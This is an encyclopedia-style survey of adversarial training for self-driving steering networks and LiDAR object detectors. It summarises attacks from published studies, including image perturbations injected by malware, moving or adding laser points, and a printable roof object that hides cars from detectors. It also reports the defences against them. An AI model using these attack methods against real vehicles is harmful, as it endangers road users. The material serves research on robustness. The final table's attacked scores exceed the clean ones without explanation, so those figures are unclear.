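# Adversarial training for end-to-end autonomous driving, and why there is less of it than for single driving modules

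## Adversarial training and the kinds of driving system

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs chosen to make it fail. At each stage, an algorithm searches for changes to the data that mislead the current network, and the network then learns to give the right answer on the altered data. Researchers developed the method largely on image classifiers in the 2010s and later applied it to self-driving cars, which use similar networks to process data from cameras and laser scanners. Most of the driving research covers single parts of a system, such as the network that locates other vehicles. Much less covers end-to-end models, in which one trained system turns sensor data into a steering command or a planned path.

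### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet gave the picture a different label. The alteration is called the perturbation, and the limit on its size is called the budget, written ε. Usually, no single input value may change by more than ε (an ℓ∞ limit), but some studies limit the overall length of the change instead (an ℓ2 limit).

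Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, which most later work uses:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input and y the correct answer, which for a driving model might be the steering angle a human chose. θ is the network's parameters, L the loss (a number that grows with the size of the mistake), δ the perturbation, S the set of perturbations within the budget, and E the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging δ for each input, while the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep even that worst loss low. A network with a low worst-case loss is safe against everything in S, but the formula gives no guarantee for perturbations outside it. Mądry and colleagues found that the accuracy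 of their network for handwritten digits dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded the budget used in training.

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at any practical cost, so training relies on approximate attacks. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for every pixel whether a slightly higher value would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

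x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

One step of this kind works well where the loss changes in a nearly straight line across the budget, but where the loss curves, the direction that was harmful at the original image may no longer be harmful further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps. It starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there and moves each pixel by a small amount α in the harmful direction. If a pixel is then more than ε from its original value, the algorithm moves it back to that limit, which is the "projection" in the name. It then repeats the process from the new point. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255.

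They also checked how much PGD was likely to miss. They ran it from 100,000 random points around the same image, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. Training with FGSM worked poorly at large perturbation budgets. The networks learned to handle the narrow range of perturbations FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD.

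Adversarial training runs such an attack inside the ordinary training loop. For each batch of data, the algorithm perturbs the inputs to fool the current network, then updates the network's parameters on the perturbed batch. It computes new perturbations for each batch because earlier ones may no longer fool the updated network. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, which weighted clean and FGSM-perturbed images equally, adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more.

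### A worked example: linear steering

A simple steering model shows why tiny perturbations do harm and what adversarial training does about them. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used camera images of 128 × 128 pixels and steering angles rescaled from −1 to 1. With three colour values per pixel, each image holds 49,152 numbers. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.001.

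Let the attacker change every number by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best attack raises each input whose weight is positive and lowers each input whose weight is negative, so that every change pushes the steering the same way. The output then shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

0.01 × 49,152 × 0.001 ≈ 0.49

That is about a quarter of the full range from −1 to 1, and well above the deviation of 0.3 that Deng and colleagues count as a successful attack. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have magnitude 0.001 and each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical shift is about 0.002, roughly 220 times smaller. The attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which is very large for camera images.

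Now take the model's absolute error, the distance between its output and the angle the human driver chose. The attacker can always push the output further from the correct angle, so the worst case is

|y − ŷ| + ε · Σ|wᵢ|

where ŷ is the model's output on the unaltered image. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove the general version, which covers other kinds of size limit. Adversarial training of this model therefore means minimising the ordinary error plus a penalty on large weights. That comes close to the Lasso, a much older statistical method that adds the sum of absolute weights to the training objective. In the example, halving the weights would cut the attacker's reach from 0.49 to 0.25, under the threshold of 0.3.

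Because the penalty shrinks the model's weights, it also makes the model respond less to the road. Ribeiro and colleagues show that, for squared error, the best solution above a certain ε sets every weight to zero. Such a model gives the same output for every camera image, so perturbations don't affect it, but it can't steer. On the test drives that Deng and colleagues used, a model that always predicts "straight ahead" has a root-mean-square error of 0.207, compared with 0.091 to 0.106 for their three trained networks.

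Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the example applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to explain their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found evidence against it. An image and its FGSM counterpart usually lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The example is best read as showing that many small changes can add up, but it does not give the size of the effect in a real driving model.

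### What robustness costs

Ordinary training runs each batch through the network once to get the loss and once backwards to get the gradient, then updates the parameters. Each step of a PGD attack needs its own forward and backward pass before that update. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), an attack of k steps means each batch takes k + 1 times as much computation, and the harder problem may also need more passes over the data. Other ways of counting give somewhat different multiples. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts a ten-step attack at nine times the computation of a normal training step. Once trained, the network runs as fast as any other of its size.

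Early adversarial training was slow even on small images. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that seven-step training on CIFAR-10 took about four days on one graphics processor of the time, and proposes reusing the gradient from each parameter update to build the next perturbation. *Fast is better than free* (2020) returned to one-step attacks to reduce the computation. Adversarial training can also require a larger model, which adds more computation. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same category, although ordinary training of the same networks succeeded.

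Robust networks also tend to do worse on unaltered inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained version's accuracy was 45.8%.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explain why with a toy problem. A model must choose between two labels. One feature of the input agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, while many others are each shifted only slightly towards it on average. Averaging these weak features gives over 99% accuracy, so ordinary training relies on them. An attacker who can move each one by twice its average shift makes them favour the wrong label, and accuracy falls below 1%. A robust model has to do without them and accept 95%. Tsipras and colleagues prove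 that in this problem any model with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much data it sees. The weak features correspond to the thousands of small weights in the steering example. With few training examples, however, they found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, because it acted as extra data.

Nine years after Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training still tends to lower accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones, matching them by architecture where possible. The adversarially trained models lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points of clean accuracy, depending on the dataset and budget. Only two beat their ordinary counterparts, each by less than half a point. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.28%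 under a standard set of attacks. More computing power alone looks unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues project that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because even people can no longer recognize the original category of some attacked images. *Robust Alignment* (2026) proposes a new training method and compares it with nine other recent attempts to reduce the same trade-off.

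All these figures come from image classification. A driving model outputs continuous quantities, so its errors are measured in degrees of steering or metres of path, and researchers have to decide how large an error counts as a failure.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

The traditional self-driving system is a modular pipeline. A perception module finds vehicles, pedestrians and lanes in the sensor data, a prediction module forecasts where other road users will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can build and check each module separately. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the weakness is in how the modules fit together. A detector may score well on measures that have little to do with planning, and a predictor may produce forecasts that the planner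 cannot use. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) notes that mistakes also accumulate from one module to the next.

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) defines end-to-end driving as treating the whole pipeline as a single machine-learning task. The term now covers systems with little in common.

A steering network is the oldest and simplest kind. It takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle, having learned to imitate recorded human drivers. ALVINN showed that this was possible before deep learning, and PilotNet, from 2016, became the modern reference point by steering a real car on real roads. Such networks have trouble once they drift from what the human drivers did, because the recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

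Planning-oriented models, such as UniAD and VAD, are single systems with modules for perception, prediction and planning. The modules are trained jointly, and the planning objective shapes all of them. These models usually output a path as a series of points for the next few seconds. An attacker, or someone training a model to resist attacks, can intervene in more places than in a steering network and can choose among several losses.

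A vision-language-action model starts from a vision-language model, a large network already trained on images and text. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such a model as a backbone that combines camera images, the car's own motion and written instructions, and an action head that turns the result into driving. Some heads write the path as text, and others compute the numbers directly. The examples listed in *ExploreVLA* (2026) include EMMA, ORION, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1. In some designs, the language model only advises a separate, faster planner.

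### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

Driving researchers use "adversarial training" to mean two different things. In one, the adversary alters what the car senses but not the road itself. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way, starting from the min-max formula above with a driving model in place of the classifier. A faint pattern on the image does not change where the other cars are, so the recorded path of the human driver is still correct and can still be used for training.

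In the other, the sensors work perfectly and the adversary is another road user. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, a method whose name stands for closed-loop adversarial training, write the problem as

max over π of min over f in F of J(π, f)

where π is the driving policy, f the behaviour of the surrounding traffic and J the total reward, which rises with progress towards the destination and falls with a collision. The traffic tries to make the reward as low as possible and the policy learns to keep it high. In a typical scene, a neighbouring car suddenly cuts into the lane. The set F takes over the role of ε: it admits only traffic that could plausibly occur, since otherwise the policy would learn to dodge cars that no one drives.

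The two kinds of adversarial training differ in what counts as a correct response. A model given a perturbed image should drive exactly as it would have without the perturbation. If a car cuts in, the model should change what it does, for example by braking, and the recorded human path no longer shows the correct response. Training for such situations therefore tends to use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward, inside a simulator. Either kind of training may leave a model unprepared for the other problem. For example, a model trained on thousands of perturbed images may never have encountered a dangerous cut-in. How much adversarial training end-to-end driving has received depends heavily on which kind one counts.

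### Attackers and tests

A result against perturbed input means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can see, change and aim at. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute gradients, as FGSM and PGD require. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only feed in inputs and observe outputs. Black-box attackers commonly build a substitute network and compute perturbations against it, which often work on the real target too. A network's accuracy can differ greatly between white-box and black-box attacks. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step white-box attack, and 64.2% when the perturbations came from a separately trained copy.

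Papers define black-box and white-box attackers differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who knows the model's architecture but can alter only its basic input, such as the images. Their white-box attacker can also inject noise between the internal modules, which no one could do by altering a road or a camera lens.

Researchers score driving models in two main ways. The first, open-loop testing, feeds the model a recorded drive and compares its plans with what the human driver did. The recordings most often come from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 scenes recorded with six surrounding cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Planning error, also called L2 error, is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human's, usually over the next one, two and three seconds. UniAD, for instance, averages 0.69 metres in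 Hu and colleagues' table. The open-loop collision rate is the share of plans that would hit another road user at its recorded position.

Open-loop scores are easy to compute and repeat, but the plan never moves the car, so the test cannot show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes. The scores can also overstate how well a model drives. According to *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), a planner can get good nuScenes scores just by using the car's current motion, although the scores still separate good methods from bad ones on turns. A model that mostly extrapolates the car's speed and heading would therefore seem robust to altered images while hardly using them.

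In closed-loop testing, the model drives in a simulator and each action changes what it sees next, so a small steering error can fade or grow into a crash. CARLA, a simulator that renders artificial city streets, is the usual choice for models that drive from camera images. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor that shrinks with every collision or traffic violation. The closed-loop collision rate is the share of test drives in which the car hits something. MetaDrive is a lighter open-source simulator that can load recorded traffic. Zhang, Li and colleagues loaded it with 500 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded road-user movements, and altered the path of one vehicle in each.

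*DriveE2E* (2025) identifies two weaknesses of closed-loop tests: people often design the scenarios by hand, and simulated drivers can behave unrealistically. Replaying recorded traffic avoids the second problem, but the other cars do not react to the car under test and may drive into it when it does something the original driver did not.

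## 2020–2024: Adversarial training of single-network steering models

By 2020, researchers were applying adversarial training to steering networks, the earliest end-to-end models. The adversary altered the sensor data, usually a single camera image, and not the traffic. The training made networks much more tolerant of poor image quality but did little against strong attacks. In closed-loop tests, adversarially trained networks drove worse than ordinary ones.

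### Five attacks on three networks

Deng and colleagues trained three steering networks on 33,805 front-camera frames published by the online school Udacity, and tested them on another 5,614. The smallest was Nvidia DAVE-2, also known as PilotNet, with 6.3 million parameters. Epoch, which had done well in Udacity's steering competition, had 33.6 million. The largest was VGG16, an image classifier with 68.2 million parameters, whose last layer they replaced so that it would output a steering angle. In their threat model, malware reaches the car through a software update and alters each image between the camera and the network.

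They adapted five attacks to steering. The iterative gradient-sign attack (IT-FGSM) repeats FGSM five times, with ε set to 0.01, to push the output towards a chosen wrong value. The optimization attack (Opt) looks for a small perturbation δ that produces a wanted steering change Δ, by minimising

‖δ‖₂ + L(θ, x + δ, f(x) + Δ)

where f(x) is the network's output on the unaltered image. The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second pulls the steering towards the wrong angle. AdvGAN trains a separate generator network to produce perturbations, so attacking a new image takes one pass through the generator instead of a fresh search. Opt and AdvGAN also have universal versions, Opt_uni and AdvGAN_uni, which compute one perturbation and apply it to every image.

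With full access to the networks, IT-FGSM succeeded on 36% of images on average and the other four attacks on 98%. On one road image, Epoch's steering output was −0.04, almost straight ahead. IT-FGSM moved it to 0.03, which would hardly matter, while Opt_uni moved it to 0.67. The AdvGAN perturbations resembled lane markings, which suggests that the generator had learned which features the network uses to steer. However, the attacks had different limits on perturbation size. AdvGAN could change a pixel value by up to 0.3, so part of its advantage over IT-FGSM may come from larger perturbations.

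Perturbations computed on one network rarely fooled another. In Deng and colleagues' black-box tests of the two universal attacks and AdvGAN, the success rate averaged about 4%. The exception was a universal perturbation computed on VGG16, which fooled the Nvidia network 30% of the time. Perturbations for image classifiers usually transfer much better. Deng and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on the same task learn similar boundaries between categories, while steering networks may fit the same data with quite different functions. They did not test this explanation.

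### When is a steering error a failure?

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label, but a steering network outputs a number, so researchers have to choose how large a change counts as success. Deng and colleagues chose 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1, because the success rates of all five attacks began to fall at that threshold and a path drawn with that deviation clearly turned the wrong way. They measured the deviation from the network's original output rather than from the human driver's angle, so a perturbation that corrected a bad prediction by more than 0.3 would count as a successful attack.

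Other studies use different measures, so their results are hard to compare. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) also uses Udacity images, with the steering angles divided by 25, and classifies the angles as left, straight or right using a cut-off of 0.15, or 3.75 degrees. In one example, an attack changes the angle from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees, which crosses the cut-off. A far more dangerous change, from 5 to 20 degrees, would not cross it. For the continuous output, the study divides the mean squared error with the attack by the error without it, and finds ratios of up to 69. This ratio depends heavily on how accurate the network was before the attack.

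*UniAda* (2026) reports the average steering error in degrees instead of using a threshold. Its attack produced an error of about 29.2 degrees in CILRS, a driving network trained by imitation, compared with about 1 degree for FGSM. A network that passes an FGSM test may therefore have little resistance to a stronger attack.

The continuous output also rules out some methods made for classifiers. Deng and colleagues left out two well-known attacks, C&W and DeepFool, because they depend on the boundaries between categories. Some defences also fail on steering models. One randomly crops and rotates each image before the network processes it. This causes large errors because rotating the road changes the correct steering angle, whereas rotating a photograph of a cat doesn't change its category.

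### Retraining on adversarial examples

Deng and colleagues retrained each of three networks five times, each time adding adversarial examples from a different attack to the training data. This gave 15 retrained networks. The table shows the success rates of white-box attacks on each network before retraining and the range across its five retrained versions. Clean error is the root-mean-square error on unaltered images.

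| Network | Clean error | IT-FGSM | Opt | Opt_uni | AdvGAN | AdvGAN_uni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, original | 0.096 | 59.2% | 91.2% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Epoch, retrained | 0.089–0.103 | 39.3–53.2% | 90.3–96.8% | 100% | 99.8–100% | 99.1–99.6% |
| Nvidia, original | 0.106 | 31.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Nvidia, retrained | 0.112–0.116 | 11.2–16.0% | 90.3–99.6% | 100% | 99.7–99.8% | 89.5–96.3% |
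| VGG16, original | 0.091 | 16.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| VGG16, retrained | 0.079–0.092 | 3.1–7.3% | 96.8–100% | 99.9–100% | 98.3–99.8% | 91.8–99.2% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helped somewhat against the IT-FGSM and Opt attacks but not against the other three. The evidence that it helped against Opt is weak. Opt's success rate fell by at most nine percentage points on four of the five retrained Nvidia networks and by less than one point on one Epoch network, and it rose on every retrained version of VGG16. Only IT-FGSM, the weakest attack, became clearly less effective on all three networks. Training on examples from an attack often did not help against that attack. AdvGAN, for example, still succeeded 99.8% of the time on the Epoch and Nvidia networks retrained on AdvGAN examples.

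One likely reason is that the training examples were fixed, whereas the full min-max procedure keeps computing new ones. The results therefore show that adding ready-made adversarial examples is a poor defence for steering networks, but they are weaker evidence about the kind of PGD training Mądry and colleagues used.

Adversarial retraining had a small, mixed effect on error on unaltered images. Error rose by 6 to 10% in all five retrained Nvidia networks. It fell in four of the five VGG16 networks, including by 13% in the one trained on AdvGAN examples. This pattern fits two findings from image classification, that robust training needs a larger network and that adversarial examples can act as extra data. The evidence for either is weak because it comes from only three networks of different designs.

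The other three defences also left gaps:

- Defensive distillation trains a new network to match the original's steering and the output of one of its internal layers, which smooths the gradients that attacks exploit. It cut IT-FGSM's success on Epoch from about 60% to nearly 10% and also weakened Opt, but not the other attacks.
- Anomaly detection watches the car's computer for the extra work of generating perturbations. IT-FGSM and Opt each used about 50% more graphics memory on Epoch. The universal attacks do their computing in advance, so they left almost no trace.
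- Feature squeezing compares the steering on the original image with the steering on a copy with fewer colours or some smoothing, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. At the best setting it caught 78% of attacks and raised false alarms on 5% of normal images. A stricter setting caught nearly all attacks, with false alarms on 40%.

Changing the network's design can also improve robustness. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (2022) adds attention modules, which let a network weight some parts of the image more than others, and reports robustness gains of up to 56% against FGSM and PGD attacks without adversarial training.

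### Training on the worst image corruptions

Steering networks also have to cope with fog, glare, blur and camera faults, which arise without an attacker. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) applied the min-max idea to these problems. Its adversary chooses from nine basic image changes (blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness), each at several strengths, rather than changing individual pixels freely.

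In each round, the algorithm tests the current network on every strength of the nine changes and picks the strength of each change that lowers accuracy most. It trains the network on the clean dataset plus nine altered datasets, one for each change at the chosen strength, and repeats the selection. A final stage trains on clean images alone and stops if overall accuracy starts to fall. The method doesn't need gradients with respect to the changes, which would be hard to compute for some of them, such as lens distortion.

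Shen and colleagues score networks by mean accuracy. They count the share of predictions within 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 degrees of the correct angle and average the six shares. A prediction 10 degrees off meets three of the six thresholds, so it scores 50%. The measure avoids a single arbitrary cut-off, but it gives some credit for errors that could take a car off the road.

On SullyChen, a public set of recorded drives, the method raised the Nvidia network's mean accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on clean images. The average gain was 23.9 points on single corruptions, 22.1 on combined corruptions and 13.8 on effects absent from training, such as snow and fog. Part of the gain on corrupted images came from an extra network branch that processes image frequencies. Without it, the gains were 20.7, 17.7 and 9.1 points. Training on all the corrupted datasets at once, without choosing the worst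 cases, gave 20.0, 12.0 and 7.9 points, so choosing them helped mainly with combined corruptions and made little difference elsewhere.

*AutoJoin* (Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues, 2022) drops the search for the worst case. It corrupts each image at a random strength, up to a maximum that rises during training. It also adds a decoder, a second output that tries to reconstruct the clean image, so the shared layers learn to filter out corruption while they learn to steer. The decoder is removed after training. Villarreal and colleagues call this adversarial training, but the method does not select inputs based on where the current network fails. They report mean accuracy on SullyChen with the Nvidia network.

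| Training | Clean | Single corruption | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.2% | 66.2% | 38.5% | 67.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | 87.4% | 84.7% | 53.7% | 78.5% |
| AutoJoin without decoder | 88.3% | 85.8% | 63.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoJoin | 89.5% | 86.9% | 64.7% | 81.9% |

Random corruption worked better than worst-case selection even without the decoder, and it was faster to train. On a dataset from Honda, one pass through the training data took 131 seconds, compared with 785 for the method of Shen and colleagues. Their method still scored slightly higher on Honda's clean images, with 97.1% against 96.5%.

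AutoJoin also did well against FGSM and PGD. On the A2D2 driving dataset, with the largest PGD budget, its mean accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 51.1% for an ordinary network. However, Villarreal and colleagues computed the perturbations on a separate network trained on clean images. Since Deng and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between steering networks, this result does not show that AutoJoin would withstand a white-box attack.

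### Robust networks at the wheel

An average error per frame does not show how a network's mistakes are spread over a drive. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) sort mistakes into systematic errors (on every input), transient errors (on isolated inputs) and conditional errors (only in some region of the data). They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that robust training tends to leave larger errors outside the regions it protects than inside them. In experiments with a small robot that follows a person, networks with ordinary training performed best in the real world, although certain inputs could make them crash the robot.

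The result was similar for car driving. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the curvature of the road from one camera. They used the full min-max procedure, with an iterative form of FGSM as the attack and budgets from 1 to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Each network then drove 400 runs in VISTA, a closed-loop simulator built from recorded driving, with 100 runs each in summer, winter, autumn and at night. The training data covered only summer and winter. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

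Most of the networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. At the larger training budgets, no network could drive safely. A larger convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, tolerated adversarial training better than the small baseline network. Even so, no adversarially trained network could handle autumn and night, and ordinary training gave the best driving across the four conditions. The simulated drives contained no attacks, so the crash counts measure how much adversarial training worsened driving but not how much it protected against attacks. For a car that is rarely or never attacked, the effect on ordinary driving matters more.

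Larger networks may reduce it. The driving networks had 0.44 to 7.7 million parameters. In a separate gesture-recognition task, the same researchers trained a vision transformer with 304 million parameters, using a method that perturbs both the network's weights and its inputs. It correctly classified 88.9% of new, unaltered images, compared with 94.1% for the best ordinary network, and 89.7% of the validation images under attack. They did not try a network of that size on driving.

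In *Robust and transferable end-to-end navigation against disturbances and external attacks*, Zhang, Nair and colleagues (2024) started from a review of real self-driving accidents and trained navigation models on sensor data with simulated disturbances and attacks added. They also built a lightweight network that combines several kinds of sensor instead of relying on a single camera, and report that the training made navigation models more robust both in a simulator and in the real world. Because of this work and the earlier steering studies, later claims to the first adversarial training of an end-to-end driving model depend on a narrow definition of "end-to-end".

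Most of this evidence concerns networks that process one small image at a time. The images that Lechner, Amini and colleagues used were only 160 × 48 pixels. Deng and colleagues left out the top three entries in Udacity's competition because their attacks and defences did not apply to networks that take video as input. Their study, like those of Shen and Villarreal, was open-loop and scored each frame separately. Some later work on driving policies trained by reinforcement learning updates the adversary throughout training, including *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026). For networks that steer from camera images, the most direct evidence on full min-max training is still the closed-loop results of Lechner, Amini and colleagues, which favour not using it.

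## 2020–2026: Adversarial training of 3D object detectors

A 3D object detector finds the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists near a car and marks each with a box that gives its position, size and heading. In adversarial training of detectors, the adversary alters the sensor data or adds a strange object to the scene, while the other road users behave normally. This training made several LiDAR detectors much more robust, and they lost only a few points of accuracy on clean data. However, it often did not protect them against attacks that differed from the ones used in training.

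### Why detectors suit adversarial training

A detector is trained on a single loss that adds up the errors in each box's class, position, size and heading, and an attacker can usually compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the input. Adding a faint pattern to a camera image or shifting a few laser points by some centimetres doesn't change the correct boxes, so the boxes that people drew for the original data still apply.

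Public datasets supply these boxes. KITTI, the oldest of the common benchmarks, has 7,481 labelled scenes, which researchers usually split into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. nuScenes and Waymo are larger. Researchers score the detector on each scene separately, so they don't need a driving simulator, but the score doesn't measure whether a more robust detector makes the car safer.

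The usual score is average precision (AP), which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are false alarms, on a scale from 0 to 100. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over several object classes. On KITTI, a box around a car counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.7. IoU is the space the two boxes share divided by the total space they cover. For a car four metres long, a box of the right size fails once it is about 70 centimetres too far forward or back.

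Retraining a detector also takes fairly little compute. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) compared eight detectors with 2.6 to 63.8 million parameters. All the experiments in *ScAR* (Lu and Radha, 2023) ran on a single consumer graphics card. Even so, most studies use only one to three attack steps during training to save time.

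### What an attacker can change in a LiDAR scan

A LiDAR scan is a point cloud, a list of the places where laser pulses hit something. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of altering it. To move points, they used PGD with coordinates in place of pixel values. The attack minimises

−L(X′, G) + λ · D(X, X′)

where X is the original scan, X′ the altered one, G the set of true boxes, L the detection loss and D the distance between the two scans. No point may move further than ε, which was at most 10 centimetres. To remove points, the attack measures how strongly the loss responds to each point's position and deletes the most influential ones, repeating this over ten rounds until 2% of the points are gone. To add points, it places 164 new ones at the most sensitive spots and shifts them to raise the loss.

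Similar changes can occur without an attacker. Sensor range errors move points, dark surfaces that return too little light leave points missing, and other cars' lasers add false points. On KITTI, the eight detectors kept an average of 47% of their clean mAP when the attack moved points, 63% when it removed them and 82% when it added them.

Many detectors first sort the points into small cells of space, called voxels, and average the points in each cell. Gradient attacks work poorly on these detectors because all the points in a voxel receive the same gradient and are pushed the same way, and a point that crosses into the next voxel no longer has the intended effect. Zhang and colleagues tested this on SECOND, a voxel-based detector. When they moved points by up to 7 centimetres in the direction that should have hurt the detector, its mAP rose to 103% of the clean value. Reversing the direction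 worked better, and with a limit of 10 centimetres it cut mAP to 71%.

Perturbations computed on a different detector did even more damage. Those made for PointRCNN, which reads points directly, without voxels, cut SECOND to 50% of its clean mAP. Attacks on steering networks, by contrast, rarely transferred. A good score under direct attack is therefore weak evidence that a voxel-based detector is robust, because the attack is far from the worst case that the min-max formula requires.

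### Training against an object on the roof

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed an object that someone could 3D-print and place on a car's roof to hide the whole car from a LiDAR detector. This is more practical than moving individual laser points, which few attackers could do in traffic.

They started from a sphere with 162 corner points, simulated how laser pulses would strike it on the roofs of cars in KITTI, and adjusted the corners to minimise

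Σ −IoU(y*, y) · log(1 − s) + λ · Σ ‖δᵢ‖²

In the first sum, y is a candidate box near the car, s is the detector's confidence in that box, and y* is the true box. Minimising this sum lowers the confidence of every such box towards zero, with most weight on the boxes that fit the car best. The optimisation produces one shape for all cars, and the second sum keeps its surface smooth by penalising δᵢ, the offset between a corner and the centre of its neighbours.

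The main target, PIXOR, records only whether each voxel contains a point, which blocks the gradient, so the attack on it used a genetic algorithm. In each round, the algorithm keeps the best of 16 shapes and produces new ones by combining and randomly altering the others. The final object hid 77.3% of the cars that PIXOR had previously detected. Similar attacks succeeded 57.5% of the time against PointPillars and 32.3% against PointRCNN.

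Tu and colleagues then retrained PIXOR in two ways. Data augmentation placed a random shape on one vehicle in each scene. Adversarial training alternated one update of an adversarial shape with one update of the detector, and restarted from a new random shape every 30 steps. They attacked each retrained detector with a newly optimised object and with household objects whose surfaces they had altered by up to 3 centimetres. The table shows how often each object hid the car after each kind of training, with PIXOR's AP on ordinary KITTI scenes in the last row.

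| Object on the roof | Ordinary training | Random shapes | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free shape | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Table | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Cabinet | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Chair | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Bike | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| None (clean AP) | 74.4 | 74.9 | 74.0 |

Most of the improvement came from random shapes, much as it came from random image corruption for steering networks. PIXOR was weak partly because cars with loads on their roofs are rare in the training data. Even an unaltered couch hid 23.3% of cars from the original detector. Adversarial training helped further with every object, most clearly with the couch and the table, and lowered clean AP by 0.4 points. Tu and colleagues suggest that a full attack at each training step might close the remaining gap, but they lacked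 the computing power to try it.

### Training against moved, removed and added points

Zhang and colleagues retrained all eight of their detectors on adversarial scans. To save time, they used a one-step attack for training, which moved points by up to 5 centimetres. The table gives mAP on KITTI before and after this training, on clean scans and under a PGD attack that moves points by up to 10 centimetres.

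| Detector | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.6 | 65.6 | 49.3 | 85.0 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 74.4 | 73.2 | 59.7 | 69.7 |
| PDV | 75.9 | 71.7 | 46.8 | 87.6 |
| PointPillars | 67.2 | 64.7 | 4.9 | 47.2 |
| Part-A² | 74.9 | 72.7 | 56.2 | 83.3 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.0 | 73.3 | 35.4 | 60.5 |
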